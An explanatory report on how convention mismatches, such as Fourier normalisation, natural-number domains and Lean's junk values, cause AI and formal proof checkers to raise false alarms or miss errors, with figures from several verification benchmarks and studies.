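# Convention mismatch and false alarms when AI checks technical work

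## What is a convention mismatch?

Technical work depends on conventions, which are choices among several legitimate readings of a symbol, term, default or level of detail. For example, some mathematicians count 0 as a natural number, while others start at 1. Authors often leave these choices unstated because most readers in their field make the same ones. A convention mismatch occurs when an author writes under one convention and a checker judges the work under another. The checker may then report an error that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

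Human referees have always had this problem. It has become more pressing because programs now do much of the checking. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) dates the arrival of AI peer review at production scale to 2026. In this report, a checker is any person, model or program that judges whether technical work is correct (many authors write "verifier"). A language-model checker is a large language model that receives the work as text, with instructions on how to judge it, and writes a verdict or a list of alleged errors. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks proofs written in a formal language and accepts a proof only if every step obeys that language's rules.

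A checker raises a false alarm when it reports an error in work that is correct as the author meant it. It misses an error when it passes work that contains a real one. Most researchers use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but they disagree on which is which. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 888 machine-written proofs that experts had annotated. They treat a valid proof as the "positive", so a checker that rejects one has produced a false negative. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on the model GPT-5 over published AI papers. They treat a reported error as the "positive", so an objection to a correct passage is a false positive. Kong and colleagues also use this second sense in their instructions to the model that scores the checkers, which list an objection to a step the experts had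 not faulted as one mark of a false positive. Neither usage is wrong, so the difference is itself a small convention mismatch. A reader comparing figures from the two papers can easily mistake a rate of missed errors for a rate of false alarms.

### A missing 2π

The Fourier transform turns a function into another function that describes how much of each frequency the original contains. Kielkopf (2017), in *Fourier Transforms*, warns physics students that the transform's definition and normalisation "are not standardized". Cook, in *Fourier theorems under various conventions*, lists eight possible definitions and counts six as widely used.

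Suppose an author works with ordinary frequency ξ, measured in cycles:

F(ξ) = ∫ f(x) exp(−2πixξ) dx

Under this definition F and f have equal squared norms, where the squared norm of a function is the integral of the square of its absolute value:

∫ |F(ξ)|² dξ = ∫ |f(x)|² dx

The author uses this equation halfway through a proof and does not repeat the definition. The checker is used to angular frequency ω, measured in radians, which physicists in particular often prefer, according to MathWorld. The checker would also write F, but the letter G keeps the two transforms apart:

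G(ω) = ∫ f(x) exp(−iωx) dx

One cycle is 2π radians, so ω = 2πξ. Putting that into the exponent gives G(ω) = F(ω/2π), which means that the graph of G is the graph of F stretched sideways by a factor of 2π. Stretching a curve sideways enlarges the area under it by the same factor, and the change of variable (dω = 2π dξ) confirms it:

∫ |G(ω)|² dω = ∫ |F(ω/2π)|² dω = 2π ∫ |F(ξ)|² dξ = 2π ∫ |f(x)|² dx

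A formula sheet from LMS FAU, a signal-processing chair at the university in Erlangen, therefore puts 1/(2π) in front of the theorem's frequency integral. A checker that compares the author's equation with this version reports a missing factor.

A numerical example shows that nobody has miscalculated. The function f(x) = exp(−πx²) has squared norm 1/√2, or about 0.707. Its transform in ordinary frequency is the same function, exp(−πξ²), so the squared norm is still 0.707. Its transform in angular frequency is exp(−ω²/4π), whose squared norm is π√2, or about 4.443, which is 2π times 0.707. An author who accepts the report and inserts 1/(2π) without changing the definition of the transform ends up with the false equation 0.707 = 0.113 in the paper.

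### Two statements in the same symbols

As in the 2π example, a written claim is true or false only once conventions fix what its symbols mean. The author asserts the claim under one set of conventions, and the checker may test it under another. They are then judging two different statements that look the same, so both can reason correctly and still disagree.

If the checker's reasoning is otherwise sound, four cases are possible. In the examples, the author uses ordinary frequency and the checker assumes angular frequency.

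| Under the author's convention | Under the checker's convention | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | The checker rightly passes the claim | F(0) = ∫ f(x) dx |
| True | False | False alarm | ∫ \|f\|² = ∫ \|F\|² |
| False | True | Miss | ∫ \|f\|² = (1/2π) ∫ \|F\|² |
| False | False | The checker rightly reports an error | ∫ \|f\|² = (1/√2π) ∫ \|F\|² |

The author can answer a false alarm by pointing to the definition, but a miss leaves both the author and the checker satisfied with an equation that is false under the author's convention. Even when a claim is false under both conventions, the checker may flag it correctly but propose the wrong fix. For example, it will correctly reject a factor of 1/√(2π) but suggest 1/(2π), when the author's convention requires no factor.

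A convention mismatch can contribute to a false alarm even when the claim is true under both conventions. The closest category to convention mismatch in Kong and colleagues' paper is "interpretation mismatch", in which a checker adopts one reading of an object or convention and rejects an equivalent one. Their example concerns the Borel σ-algebra, a standard collection of sets of real numbers that can be built from either open or closed intervals. The checker rejected a valid proof because it used closed intervals instead of open ones. Both constructions give the same collection, so the difference in convention could not have caused the false alarm by itself, and the checker must also have missed the equivalence.

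### Kinds of convention

Most of the conventions that cause trouble fall into six kinds.

| Kind | The choice | A claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Is 0 a natural number? | "Every natural number is positive" |
| Normalisation | Where does the 2π go? | "F and f have equal squared norms" |
| Sign and orientation | Is the exponent in the transform negative or positive? | "Shifting f by h multiplies F(ξ) by exp(−2πihξ)" |
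| Variant definition | Must a ring have a unit, that is, an element that acts as 1? | "The even integers form a ring" |
| Silent qualifier | Does the claim cover every n, or only large n? | "2ⁿ is greater than n³" (false at n = 2, true from n = 10 on) |
| Level of detail | Which steps may a proof leave to the reader? | "This proof is complete" |

Sign conventions differ between fields. Kielkopf reports that recent physics papers and Mathematica's default setting use a plus sign in the forward Fourier transform, while engineers, Matlab and SciPy use a minus. He adds that confusion is inevitable when someone builds a model under one convention and runs it in software that follows the other.

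Unlike a sign or a factor of 2π, an unstated qualifier doesn't appear on the page. The clearest documented cases come from attempts to write mathematics out in full for a proof assistant. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 formal statements in Lean, many of them open problems. A formal statement is a claim written in a proof assistant's language, as distinct from its proof. It is faithful if it keeps the meaning of the informal version, and a misformalization if it does not. One entry, from a list of open problems by the mathematician Ben Green, concerns two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. It asks whether there must be a member of one set and a member of the other whose sum is composite. The formal statement originally covered every N from 1 upward. At N = 1, each set can contain only the number 1, so the only sum is 2, which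 is prime, and the answer is trivially no. Green had meant the question for sufficiently large N.

Contributors to the collection have fixed 291 misformalizations, and *Formal Conjectures* attributes 23 of them (7.9%) to implicit conventions in the source. Such direct counts are rare. The 7.9% is the share of known faulty statements that went wrong in this way, not a false-alarm rate, which would measure how often a checker rejects correct work. It also excludes errors involving Lean's own conventions, such as its inclusion of 0 among the natural numbers, because the paper classifies those errors separately.

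Conventions about level of detail are the hardest to identify because notation doesn't show them. A proof for specialists omits steps that a proof for students must contain, and both can be complete for their readers. Kong and colleagues describe a checker that rejected a valid stability argument because the argument used a standard linear approximation without restating the routine derivation. They class this as "over-strict penalization", a category that also includes harmless presentation flaws and equivalent conventions about boundaries, so its totals don't count convention mismatches separately either.

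A language-model checker's instructions supply much of its convention for how much detail to require. One set of instructions in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) casts the model as a coordinator at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who must mark a solution incorrect if any key claim is unjustified. Kong and colleagues tell their checkers to accept valid alternative methods but to "judge conservatively" when a step is plausible but under-justified. Neither set of instructions specifies how much justification is enough, so the model has to get that standard from elsewhere.

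### Typos, ambiguities and gaps

A typo is wrong under every convention. Cook's reference page contains one in its list for the angular-frequency definition, where the equation for squared norms has the factor 1/√(2π) instead of the correct 1/(2π) given further up the page. Under the eight definitions, the squared norm of the transform is always 1, 2π or 1/(2π) times that of f, so the misprinted equation is false under all of them. This suggests a rough test, which is to try a claim under each convention in common use. If it is true under none of them, it is an error. If it is true under one, there may be a convention mismatch, but the claim may still be a mistake, since an author who works in angular frequency and forgets the 2π will also write an equation that is true under somebody else's definition.

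When a text doesn't state its convention, a reader can usually work it out from the rest of the text. In *Reverse engineering Fourier conventions*, Cook (2022) shows how to use the theorems in a book to find the definition of the Fourier transform its author must have used. The convolution of two functions is a way of blending them, and its transform is the product of their transforms, up to a constant. If the book's version of this theorem has no constant, the definition has none in front of its integral. If the book gives the transform of the derivative f′ as 2πiξF(ξ), the exponent in the definition must contain both the 2π and the minus sign. Together, these two facts identify the ordinary-frequency definition.

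A text is truly ambiguous when nothing in it or its setting determines the convention. For example, an exercise that says only "let F be the Fourier transform of f" and asks for the squared norm of F has no single answer. Calling a solution wrong outright would be a guess, but a checker can properly report that the text is unclear or give a conditional verdict, such as "correct if the convention is A, wrong if it is B".

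Some cases are borderline. For one graph problem of Paul Erdős, the source for the Lean version has "subgraph", which allows edges to be dropped, but the problem needs "induced subgraph", which keeps every edge between the chosen vertices. *Formal Conjectures* classes this as an implicit convention because the problem is trivial under the literal reading, but notes that it could also be called a copying error, since Erdős himself had written "induced subgraph" in 1993. The right label depends on the history of the sentence, which a checker given only the sentence does not have.

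A gap in reasoning is a missing step that the argument needs and that the author can't omit under any reasonable convention on detail. Kong and colleagues print a machine-written proof that, among smooth closed curves around a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The proof shows only that if a shortest curve exists, it must have constant curvature and is therefore a circle. It never shows that a shortest curve exists, and the expert annotator rightly marked this as a fatal error.

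An AI judge can also mistake an acceptable omission for a gap. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared machine-written proofs with longer proofs by Heath, and two experts reviewed all 29 errors it reported. They confirmed 26 and overturned three. In those three, the judge had faulted a proof for omitting the case of the cube, which Heath covers but the statement did not require. The judge had treated the scope of Heath's proof as the standard for completeness. The three in 29 counts false alarms of every kind, though all three in this small sample have the same cause.

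### Precision and recall

A checker's precision is the share of its reported errors that are real, and its recall is the share of real errors that it reports. A convention mismatch can lower precision by causing false alarms and lower recall by causing misses.

Bianchi and colleagues measured both precision and recall for their GPT-5 checker in 2025. For precision, they checked all 316 errors it reported in 60 published papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of the errors in a published paper, so they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60.0% of them. The two figures are based on different papers and different sorts of error, and a planted mistake may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one.

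Precision also does not measure how likely a checker is to reject correct work. If a checker reads 100 correct proofs and objects to five, it has rejected 5% of the correct work, but its precision on that batch is zero because none of the errors it reported were real. Zubeldia and colleagues report the share of a checker's objections that are false alarms, while Kong and colleagues report the share of valid proofs that a checker accepts, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

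None of these ratios separates convention mismatch from other causes. The remaining 53 reports in the study by Bianchi and colleagues were false alarms of all kinds. They attribute these mostly to non-standard notation and to faults in the software that turned page images into text, but don't say how many came from each. One false alarm they describe is almost certainly a convention mismatch. A paper explicitly defined Z as a vector of probabilities, and the checker objected that Z was not one. They suspect the checker was following common usage, in which p stands for probabilities and z for the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

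## How often do AI checkers reject correct work?

The rate of false rejections varies widely between models. On one set of hard university-level proofs, models available in mid-2026 rejected between 3.6% and 33.1% of the proofs that experts considered valid. Those figures, like nearly all published ones, count false alarms of every kind, not just those caused by convention mismatch. Only one study, covering 11 valid proofs, traces its checker's false alarms to particular conventions.

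### Proofs written by models

The 3.6% and 33.1% come from VerifierBench, the part of *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* that tests checkers. Kong and colleagues had leading models write proofs for problems from undergraduate exams, doctoral qualifying exams, a student contest and textbooks. To find proofs that are hard to judge, they had an open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, check each one several times, and kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. Experts with PhD-level training then removed malformed items, leaving 888 proofs. A checker would probably raise fewer false alarms on a random sample of correct proofs, because this procedure filters out the ones that are easy to accept.

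The experts marked both fatal errors, which break the whole argument, and recoverable errors, such as notation slips, which an author can fix without changing the strategy. A proof counts as valid only if it has neither, so conventions affect the labels too. In the shortest-perimeter proof described earlier, the experts marked the missing existence argument and a sign slip. The proof defined a normal vector pointing right but used the curvature formula for one pointing left. That slip alone would have made the proof count as invalid. A reader who forgives such slips would therefore count more false alarms than the benchmark does.

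Each model judged each proof four times, and the rates below are averages.

| Model | Valid proofs rejected (false alarms) | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.5-high | 21.6% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 21.1% | 73.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 19.2% | 63.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 8.5% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.0% | 49.0% |
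| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 38.7% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 4.8% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 raised the fewest false alarms, but it also accepted 62.1% of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5-xhigh (GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting) caught almost twice as many invalid proofs but rejected about six times as many valid ones. A better model can still improve on both counts, as GPT-5.5 did by rejecting fewer valid proofs than GPT-5.2 and catching more invalid ones.

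The differences are larger on harder material. On 91 proofs of qualifying-exam problems, GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 46.7% of the valid proofs and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rejected 0.5%. The sample is small, as the percentages are consistent with 46 valid proofs, each judged four times. GPT-5.5-xhigh was also the best of the 11 models at writing proofs for the same problems, so weak mathematics probably doesn't explain its false alarms. Kong and colleagues attribute them to an overly strict standard.

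### Why checkers rejected valid proofs

Kong and colleagues sorted two models' mistakes by cause. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs. They classed 94 of these rejections as "over-strict penalization", one as "other" and none as "interpretation mismatch". Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected 17 valid proofs, 12 through over-strictness and five through interpretation mismatch. However, it passed 251 invalid proofs, compared with 112 for GPT-5.5-xhigh. The counts don't quite match the rejection rates in the table. 95 rejections at a rate of 21.1% would mean about 450 valid proofs, while 17 at 4.8% would mean about 350, so the counts may come from a different set of runs than the rates.

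Over-strict penalization includes objections to equivalent boundary conventions as well as to omitted routine steps, so we can't conclude that conventions caused five of Intern's false alarms and none of GPT-5.5's. Whether an interval includes its endpoints is a boundary convention, so the Borel example of an interpretation mismatch could arguably go in either category. The summary of GPT-5.5-xhigh's behaviour also mentions objections to "equivalent formulations", which is close to the definition of the category where it had no false alarms.

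The share of the 94 caused by conventions is therefore unknown. If leaving out a routine step counts as following a convention about how much detail to give, most of them could be convention mismatches. If only choices of notation, domain and definition count, the published totals don't show whether there were two or fifty. Neither definition clearly covers the 2π kind of false alarm, in which the author's equation is false under the checker's convention.

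The closest thing to a breakdown by convention comes from Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*. Sun tested a checker on 21 machine-written proofs of research-level problems from the FirstProof challenge. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid. The checker, which Sun built on a GPT-5.4 model, splits a proof into steps and tries to write each one out in full, with a proof or a citation for every outside fact. It accepts the proof only if every step succeeds. It rejects the proof if it confirms an error or goes five rounds without progress, so it can reject a proof without finding an error.

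This checker caught all 10 invalid proofs and rejected three of the 11 valid ones (27%), with the same verdicts in three separate trials. Simpler checkers based on GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected between 2 and 3.67 valid proofs on average and passed between 1 and 2.33 invalid ones. Sun attributes all three of the step-by-step checker's false alarms to unstated conventions:

- One proof concerned a subgroup of a real semisimple Lie group, a kind of continuous symmetry group. Specialists in the area take such groups to be linear, which means that matrices can represent them. The general definition doesn't guarantee this. The checker declined to add the assumption and could not complete the proof without it.
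- Two proofs of another problem involved a kernel, a function that measures how similar two data points are. They inverted the diagonal entries of the kernel's matrix. The stated condition, positive semidefiniteness, allows zeros there, and dividing by zero would break the argument. Experts assumed that the diagonal was strictly positive, as it is for typical kernels.

The three false alarms involve only two conventions, and one person classified them. The kernel case is borderline, since a referee who reads the stated condition literally would find a real division by zero and could reasonably ask for the missing assumption. The Lie group case is clearer. The checker accepted the proof when Sun supplied a reference solution and the original problem conditions. That fits the convention-mismatch explanation, although a reference solution helps more than stating the convention would.

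Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when simply told to look for flaws or nontrivial gaps. However, the FirstProof material was public, so the model's training data may have included discussions of it.

Another hand count suggests that conventions about detail can cause false alarms. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes 17 solutions on which a checker based on gpt-oss-120b disagreed with GPT-5.4. Manual inspection found the gpt-oss checker wrong on 13, with 10 misses and three false alarms. In two cases it was too strict about arguments that reused the same pattern of reasoning several times, where mathematicians routinely write "similarly". The 17 solutions include only cases where the two models disagreed, so they can't be used to calculate an overall false-alarm rate.

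### When the instructions make notation a criterion

Sometimes a checker objects to notation because its instructions tell it to. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed thousands of labelled proofs to train models to check proofs. They had three language models judge each proof against four conditions and label it correct only if it met them all. The fourth, "Notational Rigor", includes the requirement "No ambiguous or non-standard symbols". Under another, a proof is incorrect if its final answer can be simplified.

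A grader that followed these instructions literally would reject a sound proof that defines an unusual symbol and uses it consistently. The paper described earlier, which used Z for a vector of probabilities, would fail for that reason alone. An objection to the symbol would be correct under the grader's rules but a false alarm by the usual standard of whether the mathematics holds. It isn't clear how often the clause decided a label. Yang and colleagues kept only proofs on which all five judgments agreed, checked samples by hand, and discarded 12 of the 30 groups of proofs they audited. In the groups they kept, the labels agreed with human judgments 94.3% of the time on average.

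In the same study, Yang and colleagues ran a rare test of the effect of presentation alone. They had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite their test proofs in three styles while keeping the logical structure. Their smallest trained checker judged 76.8% of the original proofs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 68.5% when the proofs were written like a textbook, 67.5% when they were written like a research article, and 58.2% when they were written like posts on a mathematics forum, where writers are brief and assume more knowledge. The original test set had 141 correct and 97 incorrect proofs, so a checker that accepted everything would have scored 59.2%.

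This is good evidence that conventions about detail affect verdicts, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate. The accuracy figures combine false alarms with misses, and the rewriting model may have added or repaired errors.

False alarms also occur when a checker only has to judge a final answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such systems, reports that one language-model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. Another model, AceMath-7B-RM, rejected 39.2% of correct responses on a different test. The survey notes that specialised checkers miss valid variants of an answer, but these percentages don't show how many of the rejections had that cause.

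### Published papers

Studies of published papers mostly measure precision instead, because nobody has a large stock of papers known to be free of errors.

The GPT-5 checker built by Bianchi and colleagues first lists possible mistakes in a paper, then re-examines each one in a separate model call and removes suspected false alarms. The 83.2% precision reported earlier applies to the items left after this filtering. The instructions limit the checker to objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, faulty derivations, miscalculated tables, bad cross-references and incorrect definitions. They exclude novelty, experimental design and writing quality.

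These rules count a typo in an equation as a mistake, which makes high precision easier to reach. The researchers, who did the checking themselves, judged only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes to be substantive, meaning that they could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. If only substantive mistakes count, precision is 27% (86 of 316 reports).

The checker was also far too sensitive to use as a pass-or-fail test. It reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 papers from leading AI venues, and it averaged nearly one false alarm per hand-checked paper.

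One of those false alarms is hard to assign to a single cause. A paper used indentation to show which "if" an "else" belonged to in an algorithm. The checker attached the "else" to the nearest "if" instead and reported an error. Bianchi and colleagues class this as a fault in the text extraction. But programming languages such as C match an "else" to the nearest "if", so the checker may have followed that convention once the indentation was lost.

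Newer models do better on this measure, though not on mathematics. Zubeldia and colleagues ran twelve reviewing systems, several based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, on unaltered copies of 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false. But among the frontier systems' pooled objections, 30% of those about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Of those about general issues, such as a mismatch between methods and results, 3% were false. Mathematical objections made up half of all false alarms.

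Unstated conventions are most common in mathematics, so they may account for some of this difference. The study can't confirm this, for two reasons. First, before the objections were counted, a model set aside those that were open to interpretation, which would have removed some disputes about conventions. Second, the mathematics module of the team's own reviewing system judged the mathematical objections automatically. The module relies on computer algebra, which can test a formula only after it has been translated into code. If the translation assumes the wrong convention, the module may mark a sound objection as false or a false one as sound.

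The percentage of objections that are false can mislead, because it can rise even when the number of false objections falls. In the same data, GPT-5.5 made 131 objections to the machine-learning papers when given a one-sentence prompt, and 12 of them (9%) were false. With detailed instructions it made 69, and nine of them (13%) were false.

An older study reports much lower precision. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, tested five models from the first half of 2025 on 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv after admitting a specific critical error. Each model could report up to five critical problems per paper. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding the admitted error in 48.2% of the papers. The models' estimated precision ranged from 23.3% to 36.4%.

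These precision figures are rough because no human checked the reports. Two models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as judges, and a report counted as real only if both agreed. For o3's reports, precision was 55.0% with Gemini as the judge, 36.9% with o3 itself as the judge, and 29.5% when both had to agree. The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of checker. The gap between these results and the 83.2% precision that Bianchi and colleagues found also reflects a narrower definition of error, older models and the lack of a second pass to filter the reports.

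Many other tests measure only missed errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used models to insert errors into papers accepted at a machine-learning conference. Each error undermined one of the paper's main claims, and the researchers discarded any that the inserting model could easily find again. This left 713 papers with one planted error each. A checker could return up to ten suspect passages, ranked by importance. GPT-5 performed best, but the error was in its top-ranked passage for only 9.0% of papers, among its top three passages for 19.2%, and among all ten for 39.1%.

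The other passages may have been false alarms or real errors already in the papers, and Xi and colleagues did not try to tell them apart. In their results, finding the planted error in 39.1% of papers instead of 9.0% requires reading up to ten times as many reports. ArxivMathGradingBench, used in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), also scores checkers on whether they locate known errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested reviewing systems on 100 planted errors, adds that running many papers through such models turns up fake errors that somebody has to rebut.

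Individual mathematicians can see fewer false alarms. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas of research. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. One was in a proof in his own paper, which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found a few months after his co-author had noticed it independently. Some of the others were theorems that have counterexamples.

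Five out of five is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a higher precision than the other studies found. If each report had an independent 83.2% chance of being real, all five would be real about 40% of the time. Castillo-Ramirez calls the experiment small and says he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed. As an expert in the field, he could also recognise its conventions and check a concrete objection in minutes, which most users can't do.

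### Why rare false alarms can outnumber real errors

A checker can be right about almost every step and still produce mostly false reports, because correct steps far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose a proof has 200 steps, of which one is wrong. The checker has an 80% chance of finding the wrong step and a 2% chance of objecting to any given correct step. (These figures are invented.) On average, it produces:

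- real errors reported: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8
- false alarms: 199 × 0.02 = 3.98
- precision: 0.8 / (0.8 + 3.98) ≈ 17%

About five in six reports are false. Halving the false-alarm rate to 1% reduces the expected number of false alarms to 1.99 and raises precision, the share of reports that are correct, to about 29%. Always finding the wrong step while keeping the 2% rate would raise precision to only about 20%. In a long, mostly correct proof, reducing false alarms improves precision more than finding more errors does.

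The effect on a correct proof is more severe. If the checker has a 2% false-alarm rate per step, makes independent mistakes, and rejects a proof whenever it objects to any step, a correct 200-step proof passes with probability 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. At 1% per step, it passes only 13% of the time. A 2% rate is plausible. The shortest-perimeter proof in VerifierBench has ten steps, and for a valid proof of that length, GPT-5.5-xhigh's 21.1% rejection rate would correspond to about 2.3% per step.

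Precision also depends on how many errors there are to find. The 60 papers that Bianchi and colleagues checked by hand contained more than four confirmed mistakes each, most of them minor. If the same checker read more careful papers with one mistake each, found that mistake 60% of the time, and still raised 0.88 false alarms per paper, its precision would drop from 83% to about 41%. Careful authors should therefore expect a larger share of the reports they receive to be false.

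Convention mismatches violate the assumption that mistakes are independent. A checker that assumes angular frequency may wrongly flag every Fourier transform in one paper, but that assumption causes no false alarms in a paper that never uses the transform. Because these false alarms share a cause, correcting a single assumption can remove them all.

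## What conventions does a proof assistant impose?

A proof assistant prevents some convention mismatches by fixing its conventions in advance. In Lean, every symbol has an exact definition that anyone can look up. A proof must also reduce to elementary steps that a program can check, so nobody has to judge how much detail is enough. Mismatches can still arise when a person or a model translates an informal claim into Lean, because some of Lean's conventions differ from those that most mathematicians use.

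### What the kernel certifies

In a Lean file, a formal statement comes with a proof, which is code that Lean expands into a chain of logical steps. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, barring a bug in the kernel.

The kernel does not check the informal claim. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers. They point out that the kernel does not certify that a formal statement matches the intended problem, or that the original problem was correct. The same limit applies to research. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, notes that a proof of a weakened formal statement does not by itself settle the intended conjecture.

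To understand a formal statement, a reader also has to know the definitions it uses. Most of these come from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, which has over 100,000 definitions according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

### Why 2 − 3 = 0

Every value in Lean has a type, such as natural number (ℕ), integer (ℤ) or real number (ℝ). A function must return a value of the right type for every input it accepts. Subtraction on ℕ must therefore return a natural number even for 2 − 3, where the usual answer, −1, isn't one. Lean's designers chose 0 instead. For the same reason, 2/0 = 0 in Lean, and the real square root of −1 is 0. Lean users call such results junk values.

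Junk values don't make Lean inconsistent. Lean's division on the real numbers agrees with ordinary division when the divisor is nonzero, and returns 0 when the divisor is zero. The usual contradictions from dividing by zero rely on the rule b × (a/b) = a, which Mathlib states only for b ≠ 0.

The designers could have made division require a proof that the divisor isn't zero, but every formula containing a division would then have to include a proof. They could also have made division return a special "undefined" value, but every later operation would then have to handle that case. With junk values, formulas stay short, and only the theorems that need a condition have to state it. Many theorems need no condition. For example, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds in Lean even at c = 0, because both sides are 0. For natural numbers, a − b ≤ c is true exactly when a ≤ b + c, even if b is larger than a.

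There are also good reasons to count 0 as a natural number. Lean builds ℕ from two rules: 0 is a natural number, and every natural number has a successor. Including 0 makes ℕ suitable for counting, since a list or set can be empty. It also gives addition a neutral element. Authors who want to start at 1 can add the condition n > 0 or use a separate type for positive numbers.

The hazard is that a familiar formula can change its meaning without any visible sign. Consider two claims:

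- "(n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n." A mathematician would call this true, but in Lean it is false at n = 0, where the left side equals 1.
- "Some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0." A mathematician would call this false, but in Lean it is true, because x = 0 works.

Someone who applied Lean's results to the ordinary versions of the claims would raise a false alarm about the equation and miss the error in the claim about 1/x.

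The type of a number can also change the answer. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of 1/2 × 2, which equals 1 in the rational numbers but 0 in the natural numbers, where division rounds down. If a problem asks for the value without specifying a type, Lean infers the type only after processing both sides of the equation, so a solver can get either answer accepted. The project now has authors declare the answer's type separately.

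Mathlib also settles several of the conventions discussed earlier. Its Fourier transform uses ordinary frequency, and its rings have a unit. An author can write out a different definition, but must then prove that it is equivalent to Mathlib's before using Mathlib's theorems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of a perfect set, for which mathematicians move freely between two definitions. One collection of problems first described it as a closed set equal to its set of cluster points, and a later version used Mathlib's definition.

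### Fermat's Last Theorem at zero

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the blog Xena, shows how easily a translation can go wrong in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives this Lean version:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because ℕ includes 0. For example, 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and more generally any choice with a = 0 and b = c is a counterexample. Adding the conditions a > 0 and b > 0 repairs the statement, since any c with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ must then be positive too.

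A program that tried to disprove the faulty version would probably find a counterexample quickly, and the kernel would accept the disproof. The disproof would be correct about the code but a false alarm about Fermat's theorem. Hales reports that Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of the theorem in September 2026.

Unlike many objections from language models, this false alarm includes its own explanation, since anyone who sees the values 0, 0, 0 and 3 can tell which condition is missing. People are more likely to be misled when they see only the verdict "disproved".

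### What went wrong in 291 formal statements

The 291 repaired misformalizations in the *Formal Conjectures* collection fall into three levels, according to where the fault arose, and these levels contain six types of fault. At the translation level, the source was accurate and explicit, but the person or model translating it made a mistake. At the underspecified level, the source was accurate but left out a detail. At the source level, the informal text did not match what its author intended.

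| Level | Type | What went wrong | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean parses the code differently from how the translator expected | 9 (3.1%) |
| Translation | Semantic | The translator overlooked how Lean represents a type or operation | 103 (35.4%) |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The code changes or omits something that the source states | 140 (48.1%) |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The source leaves out a condition that experts would supply | 23 (7.9%) |
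| Source | Reporting | The wording changed as later texts repeated the problem | 15 (5.2%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a mathematical error | 1 (0.3%) |

No row measures convention mismatch exactly, because the semantic faults include both clashes with Lean's own conventions, such as truncated subtraction, and other misunderstandings of Mathlib. Adding all the semantic faults to the implicit conventions gives 43.3% of the total (126 of 291), so the true share probably lies between 7.9% and 43.3%.

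**Polynomial growth.** This semantic fault concerns groups, which are sets with an operation such as addition. Given a finite set of elements that generates a group, you can count the elements reachable by combining at most n of those generators or their inverses. The group has polynomial growth if this count is at most C × nᵈ for some fixed C and d. The integers under addition should qualify. Starting from 0, you can reach the 2n + 1 integers from −n to n in at most n steps of +1 or −1, and 2n + 1 ≤ 3n for every n ≥ 1.

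The original Lean definition also required the inequality at n = 0. There the count is 1, because you can reach only the starting point, but C × 0ᵈ is 0 for any d above 0. So d had to be 0, which meant the count could never exceed a constant. Only finite groups met that condition, so the integers failed the definition. Contributors fixed it by requiring the inequality only for n > 0.

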